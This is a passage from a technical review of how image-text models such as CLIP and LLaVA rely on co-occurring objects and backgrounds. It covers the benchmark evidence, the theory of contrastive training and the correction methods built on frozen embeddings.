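A hypothetical example shows how much averaging can raise the correlation. Suppose accuracy rises steadily from 33% for the rarest pairs to 47% for the most common. Across 200,000 individual pictures, the correlation between PMI and a correct answer would be about 0.08. Sorting the same pictures by PMI into 20 equal groups and averaging each group would raise it to about 0.99.

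The high correlation is still useful evidence that the trend is regular and does not depend on a few strange pairs. But PMI would be almost useless for predicting whether the model will get a particular picture right, since in the example it explains less than 1% of the variation between individual answers. The 14-point difference is a better guide to the size of the effect. Neither the correlation nor the difference is enough to establish that the captions caused the effect.

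### Pasting a small object into a photograph

Qu and Xie's second test avoids odd-looking targets by using real ImageNet photographs. To make ImageNet-Paste, they generated a picture of each accessory on a white background, cut it out, and pasted it at a random position in a photograph. The pasted object was at most 10% of the photograph's size. They chose accessories with a range of PMI values for each class, so the difficult classes should not all have low PMI values.

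The correlation was weaker on ImageNet-Paste, at 0.75, but accuracy was still 10 points higher with the most closely related accessories than with the least related. ImageNet-Paste is better evidence than GenPairs that the accessory affects accuracy, because the target objects are real and every picture includes a cut-out accessory.

It is less clear whether unrelated objects lower accuracy or related ones raise it. A puppy pasted into a photograph of a retriever may be further evidence for the correct label, whereas a pasted stapler is only a distraction. Comparing accuracy on each kind of picture with accuracy on the original photographs would separate the two effects.

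Qu and Xie then trained the model further on ImageNet photographs with pasted objects. On new pictures of the same kind, the difference fell from 10 points to 1. On GenPairs, however, this training changed the correlation little more than the same training on unedited photographs did. Qu and Xie suggest that the two tests measure different things. The model may have learned to ignore small cut-outs, which would not help when the accessory is a natural part of the scene.

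### Companions in ordinary photographs

*Mitigating Spurious Correlations in Multi-modal Models during Fine-tuning* used an object detector instead of captions to look for objects that appear alongside a class in unedited ImageNet photographs and help CLIP recognize it. For each class, the researchers compared the accuracy of OpenAI's CLIP ResNet-50 on pictures with and without each detected object. They then judged whether the objects with the largest differences in accuracy were part of the class or just tended to appear with it.

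This is how they found that CLIP depends on babies to recognise pacifiers. CLIP also did 45.2 points better on can openers when the picture included a can, and tended to confuse them with letter openers when it didn't. It did 15.2 points better on whistles with a ring in the picture, and 8.4 points better on pencil sharpeners with a pencil.

Selecting the largest differences exaggerates them, as it did for the backgrounds in CounterAnimal. The pictures can also differ in other ways, since a pacifier without a baby may be in its packaging, for example. A can is also reasonable evidence that an ambiguous metal tool is a can opener, so the can opener result may reflect unclear photographs as much as a shortcut.

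Some well-known correlations had no such effect. In CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits, few of the men are blond, and networks trained on it often get the blond men's hair colour wrong. The same researchers found that CLIP was no less accurate for blond men, so a correlation in a test dataset is not enough to predict CLIP's mistakes.

### New combinations that cause little trouble

Wiedemer, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Pretraining Frequency Predicts Compositional Generalization of CLIP on Real-World Tasks*, found that CLIP handles new combinations of objects almost as well as familiar ones. They concluded that it learns to recognise each object independently, which seems to contradict Qu and Xie's conclusion.

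They tested CLIP models on Flickr-1K and COCO-5K, two collections of ordinary photographs with captions. The models had to find the photograph that matches a caption, or the reverse, and were counted as correct if the right match was in their top ten. For each model, they selected the test examples whose objects had all appeared in its training data, but never all in the same training example.

Accuracy was similar for new and known combinations when the models searched for photographs, and slightly lower for new combinations when they searched for captions. In both cases, accuracy depended on how often the individual objects had appeared in training. Wiedemer and colleagues summarised these frequencies with their geometric mean, which a rare object pulls down sharply. If one object appeared 100 times and another a million times, the geometric mean was 10,000.

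Both results can be true because Wiedemer and colleagues called a combination new if its objects had never all appeared together, even if every pair of them was common. A training set might include many pictures of dogs with balls, balls with benches and benches with dogs, but none with all three. Between 89% and 98% of the examples in the caption search counted as new, so many of the new combinations can't have been strange. Wiedemer and colleagues leave the effect of individual pairs as an open question.

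Their task is also easier, because a model can find the right photograph from one or two of its objects and a near miss still counts, whereas Qu and Xie's model had to name one object exactly. Even with a drop of 10 or 14 points, a model could still recognise most of the objects in unlikely pairs that it would recognise in likely ones.

### When a language model answers

In LLaVA and many other chat models, a small network converts the output of a CLIP-style image encoder into a form that a language model can process. If the encoder represents an object poorly because of its surroundings, the language model may be unable to recover it. LLaVA lost accuracy on CounterAnimal's hard photographs, but that test could not show which component was responsible.

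Qu and Xie looked for the PMI effect in LLaVA-1.5-7B, a model from 2023. They tested the public version, which uses OpenAI's CLIP, and one they trained with a CLIP encoder trained on LAION-400M. They used general questions about pictures from VQAv2 and questions from TextVQA that require reading text in the picture. For each question, they averaged the PMI of the word pairs in the question and its correct answer.

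| Test | Encoder's training data | Accuracy difference, top and bottom 5% of PMI | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextVQA | LAION-400M | 15 points | 0.70 |
| TextVQA | OpenAI | 10 points | 0.76 |
| VQAv2, open-ended | LAION-400M | 15 points | 0.62 |
| VQAv2, open-ended | OpenAI | 13 points | 0.73 |
| VQAv2, yes or no | LAION-400M | 4 points | 0.80 |

Qu and Xie attribute the effect to the image encoder, but the language model could also produce it. Words that appear together in captions usually appear together in other writing, so a language model could guess that a banana is yellow without using the picture. Qu and Xie also found that LLaVA answered "yes" more often when the words in the question had high PMI, and concluded that it does so whatever the picture shows. However, they measured this only on questions whose correct answer was "yes".

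Hosseini and colleagues tested the encoder more directly by training simple classifiers on image embeddings, without a language model, and comparing their accuracy on pictures with and without a misleading cue. The average difference was about 6 points, similar to the 5.9 points for the chat model Qwen2-VL on the same dataset. Some of this difference could have come from the classifiers' own training pictures, but a difference remained when the researchers changed the size and mix of the training set.

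The language model also contributes to these errors. When Hosseini and colleagues asked Qwen2-VL whether an object was present in completely black images, it answered "yes" up to 6.6% of the time. The wording of a question can also mislead a model. *When Prompts Override Vision* (2026) gives the example "What is the color of the chair?", which may lead a model to describe a chair that isn't there. Its benchmark therefore separates errors caused by such wording from failures of perception and from learned associations between objects.

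### Newer chat models

Hosseini and colleagues measured how co-occurring objects and scenery affected five chat models. For each object, GPT-4 suggested up to 32 cues, such as a road for a fire hydrant, and a detector ranked photographs by how clearly they showed each cue. The researchers then used the cue with the largest effect. The table shows how often three of the models reported an object in photographs from COCO, a large collection of everyday scenes.

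| Model | Object present, with cue | Object present, without cue | Object absent, with cue | Object absent, without cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.6 (January 2024) | 95.6% | 79.6% | 21.8% | 2.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini (2024) | 88.0% | 67.6% | 11.2% | 1.4% |
| Qwen3.5-9B (February 2026) | 96.9% | 86.4% | 6.8% | 0.3% |

Choosing the strongest cue for each object inflates these differences, and a hydrant beside a road may also be easier to see than one in a warehouse. Still, the newest model was much more likely to report an object that wasn't in the image when something that usually appears with it was.

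In *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025) started from mistakes instead of suggested cues. They collected 11,225 image questions that GPT-4o had answered wrongly. GPT-4o and then human reviewers narrowed these to 194 in which a misleading cue seemed responsible. For each, they generated ten pictures with the cue and ten without it. They kept 124 for which GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash or Qwen-VL-Max was at least 30 points more accurate without the cue.

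Co-occurring objects were the cue in a third of the final set. In one example, a model said that a person walking with ski poles was skiing. In June 2025, Yang and colleagues reported that the best of 15 models scored 37.9% on the original questions, below the 40.7% expected from guessing. This score exaggerates the models' weakness, because they had chosen questions with tempting wrong answers that had fooled GPT-4o.

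The generated pictures with the cue are a somewhat fairer test. OpenAI's o3 got 50.0% of them right and GPT-4o got 47.0%, compared with 85.5% and 82.7% of ordinary questions from the same benchmarks. Chance may have inflated this difference too. If a model had a 50% chance of being right on every picture, a 30-point difference between two sets of ten would happen by luck about 13% of the time. With three independent models, about a third of the questions would pass by luck, but 64% passed, so luck doesn't explain most of the selection.

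A warning in the prompt about misleading features raised GPT-4o's accuracy on the original questions from 16.1% to 41.9%, but Hosseini and colleagues found that similar warnings made little difference. Further training on the generated pictures helped more. It raised Llama-3.2-11B's accuracy from 41.6% to 80.0% on cues the model had not been trained on, but lowered its accuracy on ordinary questions from 73.4% to 56.8%. The model may have learned to avoid obvious answers even when they were right.

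In *ORIC*, Li, Ling and colleagues (2025) asked the simpler question of whether an object was in a photograph. In a small preliminary test, they took 50 questions from an existing benchmark, POPE, and replaced the object with either a present one that fitted the scene less well or an absent one that fitted it better. For example, they asked about a vehicle instead of a bat at a baseball field, and about a sheep instead of a truck in a field with a cow. The photographs and correct answers stayed the same.

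GPT-5's F1 score, which penalizes both missed and wrongly reported objects, fell from 100 to 60.8, and Qwen3-VL-8B's fell from 98.0 to 58.3. Random guessing would give about 50. Changing the object probably made the questions harder in other ways too. A vehicle behind a baseball field may be small or partly hidden, and a sheep is easier to confuse with a cow than a truck is.

On the full ORIC benchmark of 2,000 questions, published in September 2025, the models did better.

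| Model | Type | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | Separate image encoder | 79.6 |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | Undisclosed | 78.6 |
| InternVL3-9B | Separate image encoder | 76.9 |
| LLaVA-1.6-13B | Separate image encoder | 74.4 |
| Emu3-Chat | No separate image encoder | 64.8 |
| EVE-7B | No separate image encoder | 51.6 |

Object size does not explain all of the difficulty. GPT-5 found 94.3% of large objects on POPE and 84.3% on ORIC. It found 78.2% of small objects on POPE and 67.9% on ORIC.

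The last two rows of the table are evidence against blaming CLIP-style encoders alone. Emu3-Chat and EVE-7B do not use a separate image encoder, yet they scored lowest of the six models. Li and colleagues also chose the missing objects that CLIP rated most plausible, which should have made the test harder for models with similar encoders. Emu3-Chat and EVE-7B may be weaker for other reasons, but leaving out the encoder did not prevent errors on misleading scenes.

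Newer work suggests that training the language model can remove some of the errors while leaving the encoder unchanged. *Partition-Aware Unlearning for Removing Spurious Correlations in Large Vision-Language Models* (August 2026) reported worst-group accuracies of 32.0% for LLaVA-1.6-7B, 46.3% for Qwen3-VL-8B and 47.5% for Qwen3.5-9B. The groups were defined by whether an object and its usual context were present. Training the models to keep recognising objects without their usual context, and to stop reporting objects when only the context was present, raised worst-group accuracy to about 60% for all three.

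The image encoders did not change during this training, so their output must already have contained some of the information needed to avoid these errors. The size of the improvement is less certain, because the starting scores look low. The same paper reports an F1 of 79.4 for Qwen3-VL-8B on POPE before training, but Li and colleagues measured 98.0 on their small sample of that benchmark.

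## What theory says about contrastive training and backgrounds

Qu and Xie's caption counts suggest that CLIP-style models pick up shortcuts from their training data, but counts can't show whether the training method itself is at fault. Researchers have studied that question with simplified mathematical models. *Understanding the Robustness of Multi-modal Contrastive Learning to Distribution Shift* (Xue, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) proves that contrastive training (CLIP's matching of images with captions) can resist misleading backgrounds better than ordinary training on labels. A year later, Wang and colleagues proved that contrastive training can still produce a model that is usually wrong when the background misleads. The two results are compatible because the second proof assumes a stronger background.

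### One object and one background

In Wang and colleagues' model, two numbers describe each picture, one for the object and one for the background. The label y is 1 or −1, say for polar bears and brown bears. The background type a is also 1 or −1, for snow and grass. The two numbers are

$$z_{\text{object}} = y + \text{noise of variance } \sigma_o^2, \qquad z_{\text{background}} = \mu a + \text{noise of variance } \sigma_b^2$$

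The noise in the first number represents differences between bears. The background has strength μ, and the object has strength 1. During training, the background agrees with the label with probability p, so p = 0.9 means nine in ten polar bears are on snow. In the test, the background is random.

Each caption contains the same two numbers in another form. The encoders are linear, so each entry in an embedding is a weighted sum of the inputs. The loss is also simpler than CLIP's: the average similarity of mismatched pairs minus the average similarity of true pairs, plus a penalty that keeps the weights from growing without limit.

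These simplifications make it possible to write down what the encoders learn. With enough training pairs, and ignoring a constant factor, the similarity between an image and a text is

$$\text{similarity} \approx \sum_{i,j} C_{ij} \times (\text{image feature } i) \times (\text{text feature } j)$$

where C with subscripts i and j is the covariance, in the training data, between feature i in images and feature j in captions. The prompt "polar bear" describes only the object, so the model answers "polar bear" when this sum is positive:

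$$(1+\sigma_o^2)\,z_{\text{object}} + \mu(2p-1)\,z_{\text{background}}$$

The second term is the background shortcut. It disappears when p is 0.5, meaning that polar bears are on snow no more often than brown bears are. It depends only on whether pictures of snow tend to have captions about polar bears, so leaving the background out of captions doesn't remove it.

### The theorem and a worked case

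Wang and colleagues' theorem makes four main assumptions:

- The background almost always agrees with the label in training, so p is close to 1.
- There are many training pairs, and the inputs have at least a comparable number of dimensions.
- The background varies less than the object does.
- The background is strong, with μ at least (σ_o² + 2)/2. The researchers describe this as the background taking up a relatively large part of the image.

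Under these assumptions, the following bounds hold with high probability, apart from a term that vanishes as the number of pairs grows:

$$\text{error when the background misleads} \ge 1-\Phi(\kappa_1), \qquad \text{accuracy when it agrees} \ge 1-\Phi(\kappa_2)$$

$$\kappa_1 = \frac{\sigma_o^2+2-2\mu p}{D}, \qquad \kappa_2 = \frac{-2\mu p-\sigma_o^2}{D}, \qquad D = \sqrt{(1+\sigma_o^2)^2\sigma_o^2+(2\mu p-1)^2\sigma_b^2}$$

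Here Φ(κ) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below κ.

Suppose the object's variance is 1, the background's strength is 2 and its standard deviation is 0.5, and p is almost 1. Then D is 2.5, κ₁ is −0.4 and κ₂ is −2. The model misclassifies at least about 66% of the pictures with a misleading background and correctly classifies at least about 98% of those where the background agrees with the object.

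The proof gives the covariance between object and background as 2μp − 1, but the model's definitions make it μ(2p − 1). The proof also leaves out the background's strength in the test picture. With both errors corrected, the example gives about 81% error and 99.6% accuracy, so the published bounds still hold here, but the true failure is worse than they suggest.

### More pairs, or different pairs

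The number of training pairs affects only the error term. More data brings the encoders closer to the covariances of the training distribution, which include the shortcut. A million polar bear pictures with 10,000 on grass have the same correlation between bear and background as ten million with 100,000 on grass.

Changing the proportion on grass does help. The next table applies the corrected formula to the same example with different values of p.

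| How often the background agrees in training (p) | Accuracy when it agrees in the test | Accuracy when it misleads |
|---|---|---|
| Almost 100% | 99.6% | 19% |
| 90% | 99.2% | 29% |
| 75% | 97.4% | 50% |
| 60% | 92% | 72% |
| 50% | 84% | 84% |

Even when one bear in ten in the training data is on an unusual background, the model still gets most misleading pictures wrong. Removing the shortcut also lowers accuracy on familiar pairings from nearly 100% to 84%.

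### Fine-tuning on coloured backgrounds

Wang and colleagues' theorem does not cover ordinary supervised training, in which a model learns from labels instead of captions. To compare supervised with contrastive training, they built ColoredCOCO, a set of images showing nine classes of object on coloured backgrounds. In the training images, 80% of each class had a background colour assigned to that class, and the rest had one of ten other colours. In the shifted test, objects appeared on the colours assigned to the other eight classes.

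They fine-tuned two of OpenAI's CLIP models on these pictures in three ways: contrastive training with captions that named only the object, contrastive training with captions that named the object and the background colour, and supervised training.

| Training on ColoredCOCO | ResNet-50, familiar colours | ResNet-50, shifted colours | ViT-B/16, familiar colours | ViT-B/16, shifted colours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
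| None (zero-shot) | 69.7% | 68.3% | 73.1% | 71.2% |
| Contrastive, object named | 95.7% | 0.8% | 97.9% | 21.0% |
| Contrastive, object and colour named | 94.1% | 0.2% | 97.1% | 1.7% |
| Supervised | 94.4% | 5.3% | 94.8% | 1.3% |

Wang and colleagues concluded that contrastive training offered no meaningful extra robustness. That is a fair summary, although the ViT-B/16 trained on object names did better than its supervised counterpart. Most scores are far below the 11% expected from guessing, so the models were evidently naming the class associated with the colour.

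The colours had almost no effect on the zero-shot models, so the shortcut came from fine-tuning. The experiment therefore shows what contrastive training does with a small, heavily biased dataset, but provides little evidence about what CLIP learned from the web. Wang and colleagues also chose the fine-tuning settings by accuracy on familiar colours, which may have favoured models that relied on colour.

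CLIP's text encoder might have encoded the captions poorly, so another test used handwritten digits and replaced the captions with exact codes for the digit and its colour. The two methods again performed alike. In the version with two digits, where digit and colour each matched the label 90% of the time, both methods scored about 50% when the colours were mostly reversed.

### How contrastive training can help

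Xue and colleagues also compared contrastive with supervised training, but proved a difference between them. Their first model of the data is the same as Wang and colleagues', except that the background's strength is 1 and its variation is very small. When the object's variance is 1, contrastive training reaches about 69% accuracy on pictures with misleading backgrounds. Supervised training gets at most a third of those pictures right, by a theorem they took from earlier work. Over all test pictures, contrastive training gets at least 81% right and supervised training at most 67%, while no model can get more than 85%.

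This gap doesn't come from contrastive training being better in general. On pictures like those in training, the supervised model is slightly more accurate.

The advantage comes from comparing pictures within a class, which Xue and colleagues call intra-class contrasting. Suppose a batch contains several pictures of polar bears on snow, with captions such as "a polar bear cub asleep" and "an old polar bear swimming". The snow doesn't help match each picture to its caption, so the model has to use features of the bears. Supervised training doesn't require this, because all these pictures have the same label. A supervised model tends to rely on the background, which varies less and so seems more reliable. In the formula for the contrastive model, the object's weight is 1 + σ_o², so it grows as the bears vary more.

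In a second mechanism, inter-class feature sharing, a model learns about one class from details in pictures of other classes. Most pictures of trees show green leaves, so a model could learn that green means "tree". But pictures of wolves or ski resorts may have bare trees in the background. If the captions mention those trees, a contrastive model can learn that trees needn't be green. A supervised model is given only the label "wolf", so it learns little about trees from the same picture.

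To study this, Xue and colleagues used a model with many classes. Each class has a main feature of strength 1 and a misleading feature of strength α, and both also appear in other classes' pictures, weakened by a factor β. With 2m classes, contrastive training reaches 100% accuracy on random pairings if

$$\beta^2 m > \frac{\alpha^2(1+\beta)}{1-\beta} - 1 + \beta^2$$

For α = 10 and β = 1/3, supervised training can't exceed 60%. Contrastive training reaches 100%, but only with about 3,600 or more classes. A nine-class dataset such as ColoredCOCO gives a model far fewer chances to separate an object from its usual surroundings than web data does.

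### What the captions have to say

These results assume that captions mention everything in the picture, but Xue and colleagues also consider captions that leave things out. In the first model, a caption might say only "polar bear", without describing the particular animal. If no caption describes how the bears vary, accuracy on misleading backgrounds falls from about 69% to 50%, the same as guessing. Describing how the snow varies makes almost no difference, because it doesn't help connect the right words with the bear.

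In the many-class model, captions always name the main subject and mention each other feature with probability π. There is a sharp threshold:

$$\pi_{\text{threshold}} = \frac{1}{\beta^2(m-1)}\left(\alpha^2\,\frac{1+\beta}{1-\beta} - 1\right)$$

Above this threshold, accuracy on random pairings is 100%, and below it, at most 50%. With 10,000 classes and the same α and β as before, captions must mention each secondary feature about 36% of the time. That falls to 3% if the misleading feature has a strength of 3 instead of 10. This model has no noise, so real models are unlikely to change so suddenly. The more useful lesson is that stronger shortcuts need fuller captions, and that a wider range of subjects lowers the requirement.

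Xue and colleagues tested the first prediction with digits on coloured backgrounds. The model had to separate the digits 0–4 from 5–9, and in training the background colour predicted the correct group 99.5% of the time. Contrastive training beat supervised training when the captions, written as numerical codes, identified the exact digit, but its accuracy fell sharply when the captions gave only the group. Including the exact shade of the background in the captions made little difference.

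This may explain why Wang and colleagues found no advantage. Their captions read "a photo of a dog", or gave a code for the digit, without describing how one dog or one handwritten 3 differs from another. Under Xue and colleagues' theory, such captions remove most of the benefit of comparing pictures within a class. The theory also implies that adding the background colour to the captions would not restore this benefit, and it did not in ColoredCOCO.

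The evidence from real photographs is more limited. Xue and colleagues trained small networks on top of fixed encoders, using captioned photographs from MSCOCO and Conceptual Captions, then tested them on six shifted versions of ImageNet. The contrastive models were more robust than their ordinary accuracy predicted. But their ordinary accuracy was lower than that of the comparison models, so both scored about the same on the shifted tests. Replacing the captions with labels reduced the robustness, as did removing comparisons within a class in a separate experiment that trained whole encoders. The shifted versions differ from ImageNet in much more than background, so these experiments support the general argument better than they support a claim about backgrounds.

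### Why the two theorems disagree

The two papers use the same loss and linear encoders, and the strength of the background accounts for most of the difference.

| | Xue and colleagues' first model | Wang and colleagues' model |
|---|---|---|
| Background strength, when the object's variance is 1 | 1 | At least 1.5 |
| Accuracy when the background misleads | About 69% | At most about 34% in the worked case |
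| Supervised training on the same pictures | At most 33% | Not covered by the theorem |

With an object variance of 1 and p close to 1, the corrected formula gives 50% accuracy on misleading backgrounds at a strength of about 1.4. Above that strength, a contrastively trained model is wrong more often than right. Neither paper measures this strength in web pictures, and it probably varies widely between them. It would be above 1.4 for a small elephant beside a long railway track, and below 1.4 for a close-up of the same elephant.

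Wang and colleagues' model also has only two classes, so it leaves out what a trained network could learn about bears or snow from pictures of other things. In Xue and colleagues' many-class model, learning from other classes can overcome even a background ten times as strong as the object. The web contains thousands of subjects, but a caption often mentions only one.

Contrastive training can be better than supervised training but still not be good enough. Wang and colleagues proved that it can fail, but they based their claim that it is no better than supervised training on experiments.

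### Splitting the score into object and context

Peng and colleagues took a different approach and divided CLIP's embeddings into parts. For a picture of object x in context z, the embedding is

$$f(\text{image}) = e(x) + e(z) + r(x,z) + \eta$$

The object term e(x) is the average embedding of all pictures of that object, and e(z) is the average for that context, with the overall average set to zero. The interaction r(x,z) is whatever else is typical of that object in that context, for example of polar bears on snow. The remainder η is specific to the individual picture. Comparing each part with a prompt splits the similarity score in the same way, which shows the context's contribution separately.

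Uneven pairings entangle these parts during training. When polar bears usually appear on snow, few training examples show only one of the two. The loss then pulls the image vector for snow towards the text vector for "polar bear", and few examples counteract this. The loss also enlarges the interaction for that pair, while the interaction for rare pairs stays small. If every animal appeared equally often in every place, the model could learn to represent animals and places separately. Peng and colleagues link the size of the effect to pointwise mutual information, which Qu and Xie measured in captions.

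Their proof that the parts don't overlap assumes that object and context are independent, which is too strong. If 90% of polar bears are on snow, the average polar bear picture contains a lot of snow, so the "object" term does too. The parts separate cleanly only if each object appears equally often in each context, and in that case there is no shortcut to explain. The division is still a useful way to describe the problem, and the argument that snow is pulled towards "polar bear" agrees with the covariance term in the linear models.

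### Subtracting the background's score

The decomposition suggests a way to correct the score without further training, by estimating how well the background alone matches each prompt and subtracting that estimate. Peng and colleagues take this approach.

1. They calculate how much each patch of the picture contributes to the embedding through the attention layers.
2. They compare each patch with the class prompts. Patches that match no class well count mostly as background. Weighted averages then give one embedding for the object and another for the background.
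3. For each class, they subtract the background's score from the whole picture's score.
4. They blend the object's embedding with those of other scenes, subtract each scene's own score, and average the results.

If S is the similarity to a class prompt, the final score for that class is

$$(1-\lambda)\big[S(\text{picture})-S(\text{background})\big] + \frac{\lambda}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\big[S(\text{object in scene } m)-S(\text{scene } m)\big]$$

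where M is the number of new scenes and λ sets how much they count, usually 0.6 to 0.8.

The hypothetical example of a polar bear on grass from the first section shows how subtraction can change an answer. For simplicity, it leaves out the new scenes.

| Prompt | Whole picture | Background only | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| "a photo of a polar bear" | 0.26 | 0.14 | 0.12 |
| "a photo of a brown bear" | 0.27 | 0.17 | 0.10 |

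Peng and colleagues tried scenes from a photograph collection, from written descriptions, and from other pictures in the same test batch. The next table gives Waterbirds results for the last of these. Their appendix lists all four groups, so we can calculate the average drop from a bird's usual background to the wrong one.

| Backbone | Drop before | Drop after | Worst group before | Worst group after |
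|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32 | 44.6 points | 10.0 points | 34.6% | 71.8% |
| ViT-B/16 | 33.4 points | 5.1 points | 50.9% | 82.7% |
| ViT-L/14 | 32.1 points | 5.0 points | 52.5% | 85.7% |
| ViT-H/14 | 26.1 points | −3.6 points | 41.3% | 67.5% |

The correction removed most of the background effect, and for ViT-H/14 it slightly reversed it. That model's worst group is now waterbirds on water, because it still predicts "landbird" too often. Its worst-group accuracy of 67.5% is therefore no longer a good measure of the background effect.

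All four models were trained on LAION-2B, whereas Rubinstein and colleagues tested OpenAI's ViT-L/14, which was trained on OpenAI's data. This may be another reason why Peng and colleagues' scores for ViT-L/14 are so much lower.

The gains may be somewhat inflated because Peng and colleagues reported the best round of each experiment and used different numbers of scenes for different backbones. Taking scenes from the test batch works best when the batch contains varied backgrounds, as the balanced Waterbirds test does.

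On UrbanCars, the correction did much less. Accuracy on the wrong background rose from 37.2% to at most 48.0% for ViT-B/16 and from 32.8% to at most 36.0% for ViT-L/14, which is still no better than guessing. ViT-B/16 also improved when both cues matched the car, from 82.0% to as much as 89.6%. Removing a helpful background should not raise accuracy, so the method must also be changing something else.

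### What the theories predict for scale

This theory gives no reason to expect that more pictures of the same kind will remove background shortcuts. A larger crawl could still help if it showed animals in a wider range of places or covered more subjects whose captions mention the same details. But the benefit would come from the new mixture, so a smaller dataset with that mixture should help too.

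The theories explain less about the effect of model size. Their linear encoders can already represent the best solution to their training task, so extra capacity wouldn't help. Yet in Peng and colleagues' results, the uncorrected drops shrink from 44.6 points for the smallest model to 26.1 for the largest, with the same training data. Smaller patches may explain part of this. Larger networks may also learn finer details of an animal, which a theoretical model with a single object feature can't represent.

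Changing how objects and backgrounds are paired should help more reliably, but only if the change is large. In the worked example, accuracy on misleading backgrounds reached 50% only when a quarter of the training pictures broke the usual pairing. A filter that removes blurry pictures or bad captions would leave most of the shortcut in place if nine in ten polar bears were still on snow.

Fuller captions should help even if the pictures stay the same, depending on what they add. "A polar bear on snow" adds little to "a polar bear". Xue and colleagues' results suggest that it helps more to describe the particular bear, and to mention polar bears that appear in the distance in other pictures.

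## Whether the embedding still holds the object

When CLIP labels a polar bear on grass as a brown bear, the image encoder may have failed to record what makes the animal a polar bear. Or the embedding may contain that information, but the grass outweighs it when CLIP compares the embedding with the prompts. Only a better encoder can help in the first case, while a small correction after the encoder may be enough in the second.

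Peng and colleagues describe the second possibility using the margin between the scores of the right and wrong prompts. Leaving out the interaction between object and context, it is

$$\text{margin} \approx \text{object's lead for the right prompt} - \text{background's lead for the wrong prompt}$$

In the invented example of the bear on grass, the bear contributes 0.02 towards "polar bear" and the grass contributes 0.03 towards "brown bear". The margin is −0.01, so CLIP gets the answer wrong. If the encoder had lost the bear's distinguishing features, the bear's contribution would be about zero.

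Backgrounds seem to affect the comparison in this way. In *SegDebias*, Wu and Cai (2025) hid the birds in a sample of Waterbirds pictures and found that the remaining background tended to match the same prompt as the whole picture. *Density-Aware Translation of Spurious Correlations in Zero-Shot VLMs* reports that landbirds on water were closer on average to "a photo of a waterbird" than waterbirds on land were. The distance measure adjusts for how spread out each group is, so a more varied group can count as closer. Neither result shows whether the bird is still in the embedding.

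### Training a small network on frozen embeddings

One way to find out is to freeze the image encoder and train a small network on the embeddings it produces. The network doesn't receive the image itself, so if it can identify the bird, the embedding must contain enough information to do so.

Zhang and Ré (2022), in *Contrastive Adapters for Foundation Model Group Robustness*, used a two-layer network called an adapter. It takes an image embedding and produces an adjusted one, which the model compares with the prompts as usual. Ordinary training moves each picture's embedding towards the right prompt. Zhang and Ré added a loss that compares pictures with each other. For a picture u that CLIP misclassifies, it is

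$$\ell(u) = -\frac{1}{P}\sum_{p}\ln\frac{\exp(s_{up}/T)}{\exp(s_{up}/T)+\sum_{m}\exp(s_{um}/T)}$$

Here s is the similarity between two adjusted embeddings. The P pictures labelled p are of the same class as u, and CLIP classifies them correctly. The pictures labelled m look similar to u but belong to another class. The pictures CLIP gets wrong often show birds on unusual backgrounds, so this loss pulls their embeddings towards those of birds of the same class on usual backgrounds.

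The table shows worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds for two of OpenAI's models. The "linear layer" is a simpler classifier that takes a weighted sum of the embedding's entries.

| Backbone | Zero-shot | Linear layer | Ordinary adapter | Contrastive adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 36.6% | 7.9% | 60.8% | 83.7% |
| ViT-L/14 | 25.7% | 65.9% | 78.4% | 86.9% |

Contrastive adapters raised worst-group accuracy by 33.7 to 61.7 points across seven backbones, with at most about 1% as many parameters as the original models. CLOOB, a variant of CLIP, gained the most, but OpenAI's ViT-L/14 gained almost as much. The ResNet-50 results also show that a classifier can fail to use available information. A linear layer on ResNet-50's embeddings did far worse than zero-shot CLIP, although an adapter classified most of the worst group correctly from the same embeddings.

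Some of the gain may have little to do with backgrounds, because training also teaches the adapter which birds count as "waterbird" in the Waterbirds dataset and corrects any general bias towards predicting "landbird". But even with only 100 training pictures, including just one from the smallest group, worst-group accuracy was 20.8 points higher than zero-shot. An adapter can't learn much about birds from so few pictures, so most of the necessary information must already have been in the embeddings.

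### Retraining the last layer

Another approach is last-layer retraining, or deep feature reweighting, which trains a linear layer with extra weight on the rare groups. Dai and Joshi (2024), in *Refining Skewed Perceptions in Vision-Language Models through Visual Representations*, compared it with an ordinary linear layer and with zero-shot CLIP. Zaazou and Thomas made the same comparison for a LAION-trained CLIP model and SigLIP 2. The table gives worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds.

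| Classifier | CLIP ViT (Dai and Joshi) | CLIP ResNet (Dai and Joshi) | CLIP ViT-B/16 (Zaazou and Thomas) | SigLIP 2 ViT-B/16 (Zaazou and Thomas) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 35.7% | 36.1% | 51.3% | 50.9% |
| Ordinary layer | 72.3% | 61.4% | 61.6% | 67.4% |
| Balanced layer | 85.7% | 80.4% | 91.3% | 92.2% |
| Ordinary layer, background removed | 91.1% | 87.2% | not reported | not reported |

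The ordinary layer beat zero-shot CLIP even though 95% of its training pictures had the usual background. Much of that gain probably came from learning the dataset's two classes from pictures instead of relying on the words "waterbird" and "landbird".

The balanced layer's improvement over the ordinary one is better evidence about backgrounds, because both layers learn the same classes from the same kind of embedding. Balancing added 13 to 30 points. In Dai and Joshi's test, the balanced layer came within 5 to 7 points of the accuracy the ordinary layer reached with the background removed. The embedding therefore still holds most of the information needed to separate the two classes when the background is misleading.

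Dai and Joshi found a similar pattern in celebrity portraits. They trained balanced layers to recognise 29 attributes, such as narrow eyes and hats, that were unevenly distributed between men and women. Worst-group accuracy was above 75% for more than 25 of the attributes.

But separating waterbirds from landbirds is much easier than choosing among 1,000 ImageNet names. An embedding could preserve a bird's general shape but lose the markings that distinguish similar species. In CounterAnimal, the correct name was usually among the top five answers from OpenAI's ViT-L/14 even on hard backgrounds, which gives some hope that the embedding keeps such details. Zhang and Ré warn that their approach can't recover information the encoder failed to record, as may happen when the pictures differ greatly from its training data.

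### Switching off the parts that respond to location

It is somewhat unclear how much a trained classifier learned from the labels. Researchers can avoid this problem by removing parts of the embedding and using the original prompts instead of training a classifier.

This is possible because a vision transformer builds its embedding by addition. Each layer has several attention heads, which gather information from different patches, and a small network called an MLP, which processes the result. Each of these components adds a vector to a running total. In *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition* (2023), Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt used this to write the final image representation as

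$$z = z_{\text{start}} + \sum_{l} c_{l,\text{MLP}} + \sum_{l}\sum_{h} c_{l,h}$$

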